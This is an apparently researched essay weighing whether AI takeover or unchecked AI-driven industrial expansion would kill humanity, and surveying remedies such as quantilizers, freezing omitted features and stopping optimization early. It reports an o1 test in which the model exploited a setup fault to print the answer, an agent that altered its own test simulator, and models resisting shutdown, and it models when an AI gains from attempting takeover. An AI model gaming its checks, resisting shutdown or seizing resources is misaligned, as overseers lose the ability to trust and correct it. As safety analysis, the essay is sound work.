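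Christiano gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. He thinks the more likely causes are a war between AIs, a violent takeover by a weak AI, or an AI with a preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data center. He considers it possible but less likely that a completely indifferent AI would kill people for resources. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, accept that people might survive but call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, without giving a figure.

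Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects that either very few people would die or almost everyone would. Levin's main estimates don't assume a takeover:

- a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number in zoo-like conditions.

Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

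Levin's first reason is that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were going to boil, they would either defeat the AI or become a threat it had reason to exterminate. Levin also argues that defenses tend to hold until they collapse. For example, hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Similarly, Levin notes that about half of fatal airliner accidents kill everyone on board, while few kill an intermediate share. Finally, today's AI systems often behave erratically when they defy people, so a future one might not calmly compare what it would lose by sparing us with the value of distant galaxies.

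The argument about resistance is the most persuasive. If industry doubled every year, people would have several years between the first serious warming and lethal heat, and they would probably try to stop it. But if the AI then killed them as a threat, their deaths would not be a side effect of its expansion. The comparison with airliners is weaker because everyone on a plane suffers the same crash, while people live all over the world and some could reach shelter.

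### How do people treat other species?

A society can spend far more than a tiny share of its resources on protecting something and still destroy much of it. People, the only example we have of a species that has gained power over nearly all the others, have done this with nature. ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, a summary of a UN Environment Programme report, puts spending on nature-based solutions, such as restoring forests and wetlands, at $220 billion in 2023. That is about 0.2% of the world's economic output, or two million times a one-billionth share. In the same year, $7.3 trillion, about 33 times as much, went to activities that harm nature.

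Few of the species that scientists track have gone extinct. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (2025) counts 102 extinct genera (groups of closely related species) since 1500, or 0.45% of the 22,760 assessed. *Circling the drain* reports just under 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild over about the same period, though many small invertebrates probably vanished unnoticed.

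The number of wild animals has fallen much more. *Circling the drain* puts the total weight of vertebrates at about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, when people made up a tiny part of it. By 2015, the total was 1,850 million tons, of which livestock made up 76%, humans 23% and wildlife 1%. The weight of wildlife had fallen by more than 90%, to about 18 million tons. The 2015 figures leave out birds, amphibians, seals and sea lions, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that estimates of how many wild mammals lived before humans became dominant are very uncertain. Still, if AIs treated people the way people have treated wild animals, humanity would probably survive as a species, but at a small fraction of its present numbers.

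The historian Matthew Lowenstein makes a similar argument in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*. He writes that early industry increased the demand for horses, because railways brought more goods and passengers that needed short trips to and from stations. Then motor vehicles became better than horses at almost every job. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from over 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1970. People still liked horses, but not enough to keep using so much land to feed them. The number has since recovered somewhat because many people enjoy riding.

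Keeping all those horses would have taken far more than a billionth of the country's resources, so their decline doesn't show what people would do if saving an animal required almost none. Soares objects that many animals, such as cows, survive because people don't yet know how to take them apart and make something better. He expects the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow good meat. Humans might not be protected in the same way, because a more capable AI might find a better source for everything it now gets from us.

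National parks could be a better comparison, since people set aside land for them even when they could profit from using it. One reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* suggested that the Earth's share of the mass of the planets is comparable to, or smaller than, the share of the Earth's land in national parks. Another replied that the comparison should weigh land by its economic value, and people often put parks where the land is worth little. To an AI starting to expand, the Earth would be the most valuable place in the solar system, because all the factories would be here. It would become much less valuable once industry had spread into space, so people would be in the most danger early on.

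Species that live in only one place have died out more often than others. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (2026) finds that 3.12% of land vertebrate species living only on islands have died out since 1500, compared with 0.30% of the rest. Another 34% of the island species are threatened. People live all over the Earth, which protects them from local disasters, but if an industry made the whole planet uninhabitable, they would have nowhere else to go.

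## Does the optimization have to be extreme, and could it be stopped in time?

Optimization doesn't have to be extreme to kill people, because many ordinary competing firms could together use up the land, water and clean air that people need. Whether people could stop it depends on how soon they notice the harm, how fast industry grows in the meantime and whether they still control the machines. Mathematical results describe conditions under which correction works, and people have corrected industrial damage before, most successfully in the case of the ozone layer. Agreeing on that correction took 13 years, which would be far too slow for an industry that doubled every year.

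### Would an AI stop when it had enough?

An AI might be nearly satisfied with very little. Carlsmith points out that it could get 99% of everything it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. Suppose its objective is

U = 0.99 × s + 0.01 × r,

where s is 1 if the AI has satisfied its modest wants and r is its share of all reachable resources. If it cooperates with people, it gets the modest wants and almost none of the rest, for a score of 0.99. A successful takeover scores 1, and a failed one scores 0. The AI therefore gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI that cared only about r, and could expect a billionth of all resources by cooperating, would gain from trying at any chance above one in a billion.

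Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. People could then afford to pay it to cooperate.

Neither kind of modesty restrains an AI that is certain to win. In the example, taking everything still raises the score from 0.99 to 1. Yudkowsky thinks an AI is likely to have a similar reason to take more. If training gives it a hundred different wants, he argues, more energy can probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better, and that is reason enough to surround the Sun with collectors. Modest wants would therefore help most while people could still defeat the AI.

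Yudkowsky also argues that developers wouldn't keep an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup and used it to restart the program with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which also rewarded noticing mistakes and trying another approach.

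That is good evidence that companies select for persistence, but weaker evidence that their systems will pursue unlimited amounts of anything, since o1's task was complete once it had the answer. A persistent AI with a limited goal could still be dangerous, as in Armstrong's example of the 15 widgets, but it would have less reason to keep building factories.

An agent that settles for a good-enough plan is a *satisficer*. Yudkowsky objects that one good-enough plan is to build a maximizer and let it do the work. That plan would meet a satisficer's standard, but thousands of others may too, so the danger depends on how the satisficer chooses among them.

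### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one way to choose. She called an agent that uses it a *quantilizer*, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works:

1. Start with a set of possible actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the objective.
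3. Choose at random from the top fraction, q, keeping the original probabilities in proportion.

Suppose a factory manager is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans. The first plan would produce 1 widget, the second would produce 2, and so on up to 1,000. The last plan would produce its 1,000 widgets by poisoning the town's water.

| Who chooses | Average number of widgets | Chance of poisoning the water |
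|---|---|---|
| The manager | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| A quantilizer using the top 10% | 950.5 | 1% |
| A quantilizer using the top 1% | 995.5 | 10% |
| A maximizer | 1,000 | 100% |

The first quantilizer gets about 95% of the maximum output with a hundredth of the maximizer's risk. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the AI imitated people, so the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is bad.

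Quantilization also addresses Yudkowsky's objection. People rarely respond to a task by building a maximizer, so doing so starts with a low probability, which a quantilizer can raise only by a limited factor. This protection fails if the starting probabilities are based on the behavior of an AI company's staff, whose job is to build powerful optimizers.

The limit on harm weakens when the AI chooses many times. A 1% risk taken 100 times becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The limit also weakens when the problem is hard. If people would find a cure for some disease only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer must choose from roughly the top millionth of actions to find it reliably. A disaster that people would cause once in a billion attempts could then happen as often as once in a thousand.

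A quantilizer also gives little protection against harm that builds up from ordinary actions a person might take, such as clearing one more field for solar panels.

Developers also don't yet know how to build a quantilizer. Training one is an open problem, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter by one of the people behind the risk-aversion proposal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), agents that optimize "less strongly" would probably perform significantly worse, so this probably wouldn't be a cost-effective safeguard. The paper describes a narrower restriction, in which developers train an AI only on near-term results and on people's approval of its actions. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this kept language-model agents from learning to cheat through multi-step plans. An AI trained this way has less reason to prepare for a distant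 reward, though it could still do damage quickly.

### Freezing what the objective omits

Another remedy leaves the optimizer at full strength but forbids it to change anything outside its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model. The proxy is the true value function with every omitted feature fixed at its starting level, so if the optimizer doesn't change those features, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value.

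In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the effect is large. People who start with 2 of each keep their beauty at 2 while their happiness rises to 4, so their total rises from 4 to 6. For people who start with 3 of each, the total rises from 6 to about 6.58, close to the optimum of 6.64. Without the freeze, both groups end with a total of 4.25.

Telling a robot to leave alone a large set of things is difficult when nobody has listed them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early research tried to limit a robot's overall effect on the world, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

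Protecting survival alone is a smaller task than protecting everything people value. Critch and Krueger's list has only seven conditions, and instruments can measure most of them, including temperature, air pressure and oxygen. A strict freeze on temperature would forbid any industry that gives off heat, so people would need to set safe ranges. They would also have to trust the readings, and an optimizer can sometimes satisfy a limit by changing the measurement. The electricity company's agent, for example, altered the simulator that was supposed to test it.

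### Updating the objective often enough

People could instead keep revising the robot's objective while it acts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that this doesn't guarantee any benefit if the robot is careless, because it could raise a proxy such as a website's revenue by a tiny amount while ruining the site's community. If people can't rule out such behavior, the safest choice is to switch the robot off at once, which gains them nothing.

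They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an omitted feature only when that serves the proxy. People can then choose the proxy by *sensitivity*, the value a feature adds per unit of the shared budget spent on it. Suppose a website has a revenue score of 6 and a well-being score of 2. Because the budget depends on the squares of the scores, a small gain in well-being uses a third as much budget as the same gain in revenue. Well-being therefore belongs in the proxy, even if that means giving up some revenue.

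If the proxy contains the most sensitive features, any small improvement in it also improves true value. Larger changes can alter which features are most sensitive, so people have to update the proxy before the robot changes too much. The amount it can change between updates is its speed multiplied by the time between them, so a robot that works ten times as fast needs updates ten times as often.

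Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each update, people put only the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and hold the rest fixed. Repeating this process, with the two chosen features traded against each other each time, leads to the optimum.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and to know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Freezing the other features is also hard, because people may not be able to measure them. However, the results do give a useful rule about speed that applies even when people know much less.

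### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding method called "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, let the optimizer run, and stop it when life starts getting worse. They then look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether the world is improving, not how good it is.

The earlier factory example indicates how much time this might leave. Output and air quality both start at 3, and people die if air quality falls below 1. An efficient optimizer first uses up the spare budget, raising output to 3.58 without harming the air, so total value rises from 6 to 6.58. Beyond that point, raising output worsens the air, and total value starts to fall. The total is back to 6 when output reaches 4, and everyone dies when output reaches 4.17.

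People can therefore save themselves if they stop the factory before output grows about 16% past its level at the peak. That gives them about three years if output grows 5% a year, and less than three months if it doubles every year. If they wait until life is worse than it was at the start, they use up nearly three-quarters of that time.

Real warnings may also arrive late. Neth points out that optimization can have delayed effects, and that people may not know whether the optimizer or something else, such as a natural disaster, caused a decline. If industry doubled every year, a two-year delay in the warming and a one-year argument about its cause would use up most or all of the time between a climate problem like today's and lethal heat.

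Small-scale trials might not provide the warning either. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways a measure can fail, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the last, *adversarial* failure, an agent deliberately exploits the measure. The agent may have no reason to start until testing is over, so a long run of good results can end abruptly.

Chill optimization also needs a working off switch. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown in tests, though it is unclear how much is role-play. He thinks a reliable off switch is still arguably easier to achieve than a perfect objective. Maier is more pessimistic, arguing that training for better performance favors resistance, because a system under tight control can do less to achieve its goal.

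#### Setting a limit in advance

If people can't count on noticing in time, they could limit optimization before it starts. Maier's case for this depends on how often a proxy is wrong by a very large amount. Suppose candidates for a job have true scores from 0 to 10, but one application in a thousand gets an extra 100 points by accident. An employer who picks the highest score out of ten will usually get a good worker, since there is only a 1% chance that any of the ten scores is wrong. An employer who picks from 10,000 will almost certainly hire someone whose score is wrong.

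Searching harder stops helping if the mistakes are unrelated to ability, and does harm if they favor the worst candidates. Maier calls these the *weak* and *strong* forms of Goodhart's law, and calls it *benign* when large mistakes are rare enough for optimization to remain useful. He considers the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a proxy can go wrong in many ways. Nobody can check this, because measuring the mistakes would require an exact statement of what people want.

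Maier suggests ending training early or restricting the size of the model. But if nobody can find the breaking point, we can't be sure that a particular limit is below it. A limit on training also doesn't cap the physical effects of the finished system, because a modest AI could manage a very large industry. A limit on heat or land use would be easier to justify for survival, because we know at least roughly from physics and biology where the danger begins.

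### What happened when people industrialized?

Human industry is the closest thing to a real test. Companies pursue profit, a measure that leaves out most of the natural world, and they have had about two centuries to alter that world.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of nine *planetary boundaries*, limits meant to keep the Earth stable and resilient. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four are in the high-risk zone: climate, the condition of living nature, the flow of nutrients such as those in fertilizer, and pollution from synthetic substances. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidity, are in a zone of increasing risk. All seven are getting worse, and news.at's *Druck auf Belastungsgrenzen der Erde nimmt weiter zu* reports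 that each is further past its limit than ever before. Only the ozone layer and the global level of airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

These boundaries differ from the survival limits discussed earlier. They lie close to the conditions of the past 11,700 years, when farming and cities developed, and crossing one raises risk but doesn't cause immediate death. People's lives have mostly improved even as nature has declined. Worldwide life expectancy rose from under 50 in 1950 to over 70 today.

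Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues examined this contrast in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (2010). An international assessment had found that 15 of 24 benefits people get from ecosystems were declining, yet average well-being kept rising. They considered four explanations:

- The measures of well-being are wrong, and people are really worse off.
- Food matters most, and food production has grown.
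- Technology has made people less dependent on nature.
- The harm is real but hasn't arrived yet.

They rejected the first and found the most support for the second. The evidence on technology and delay was less clear. In a 2011 reply, Anantha Duraiappah questioned whether global findings of this kind make sense. An average can rise while people who depend on a particular forest or fishery lose their livelihoods.

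The fourth explanation matters most for an argument about extinction, because if the harm is delayed, rising well-being is a poor signal for deciding when to stop. If food explains most of the paradox, the rise in well-being depends on people protecting farmland because they need to eat, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep doing that.

#### The ozone treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes cancer and damages crops. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 countries agreed to limit the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Every country eventually joined the protocol, and production of the substances it covers fell by about 99%. Scientists expect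 ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Down To Earth reports that the recovery has recently slowed.

This is an example of restrained optimization working on a planetary scale. People noticed a decline, traced it to a cause and changed the rules while industry kept growing. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that they could develop substitutes.

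The warning came 13 years before the treaty. At today's pace, energy use grows by about 30% in 13 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow about 8,000-fold over the same period and release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

Waste heat is also more like carbon dioxide than like chlorofluorocarbons. People have known the cause of global warming for decades and control the machines responsible, but the problem keeps growing because so much of the economy depends on burning fuel. Waste heat would be even harder to avoid, because nearly all energy use produces it.

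### How much of this carries over to AI?

The industrial record supports the claim that ordinary optimization damages things its objective omits. It doesn't show that such damage ends in extinction, because no condition humans need to survive has yet gone out of range worldwide. But it is a weak test of what an indifferent AI would do, since the people who ran the factories breathed the same air as everyone else and needed healthy workers and customers.

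An AI would at first depend on people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Advanced computer chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, much of which depends on engineers' unwritten knowledge.

An AI might learn to do all this itself, but AI Impacts replies that it would have to practice before relying on those skills. An AI practicing running its own chip factories would be much easier to detect than one lying about its goals. An AI could also persuade the workers it needs to help, though they are spread across many countries and companies. One reader objected that the post overstates the obstacles because it doesn't seriously try to solve them from the AI's point of view.

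This dependence is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone suddenly and soon, but it offers much less protection against industrial expansion. Rapid growth would require robots to do most of the work, so by the time the heat became lethal, the AI would probably no longer need people. People would have the most power to intervene before the damage became obvious.

### Could people die without any extreme optimizer?

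Some people hope that a world with many competing AIs would be less extreme than a world with one. Carlsmith says he doesn't yet see a strong argument for this. Competition can make the world as a whole more aggressive than most of the AIs in it. Suppose two firms start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 20%. After 20 years, the faster firm has 85% of their combined size, and after 50 years it has almost 99%, so the slower firm's restraint makes hardly any difference to the total.

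Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human history. Many people were content to live in huts without knowing why the stars burn, but humanity as a whole spread across the land, forged stronger metals and learned what makes stars burn. Most people also stop working long before they become billionaires, but some continue and do become billionaires.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) applies this to survival. In its main story, companies adopt AI managers because they work faster and cost less than human ones. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in a network Critch calls the *production web*, and people find it harder and harder to tell whether this activity benefits them.

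By the time people are sure that it doesn't, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen. Everyone dies, although no company set out to kill anyone. Of these losses, farmland is the most plausible and oxygen the least.

Critch calls such a process *agent-agnostic* because it would continue if any one company disappeared. To see why it is hard to stop, suppose 100 companies each decide whether to expand. Expanding gains a company 1 unit but does 2 units of damage, which all 100 share equally. The company bears only 0.02 units of that damage, so it gains 0.98 by expanding, whatever the others do. If they all expand, each gains 1 and loses 2, which leaves every company worse off than if none had expanded, even though none of them is an extreme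 optimizer.

Company owners need food too, so AI managers that really served them would warn them of the danger and help them negotiate a limit, much as governments negotiated limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The scenario therefore requires a further failure. Either the AIs don't serve their owners, or the owners see the danger and still fail to agree. Climate change makes the second failure plausible, but starvation is a more urgent threat than any that climate change has posed so far, and people would have strong reasons to cooperate while they still could.

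*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why people might lose the ability to stop the optimization. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and public cooperation. If AI fills most of these roles, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, even if they keep the right to vote. Losing influence in one area also worsens its loss in others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please those companies than its citizens, and the companies can pay for media that make the change seem normal.

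Kulveit and colleagues consider the permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe in itself, but their argument doesn't show that anyone would die. Combined with Critch's story, though, it weakens the hope that people would stop the expansion once food became scarce. People would lose their bargaining power as AI replaced their work, which could happen well before industry needed their farmland.
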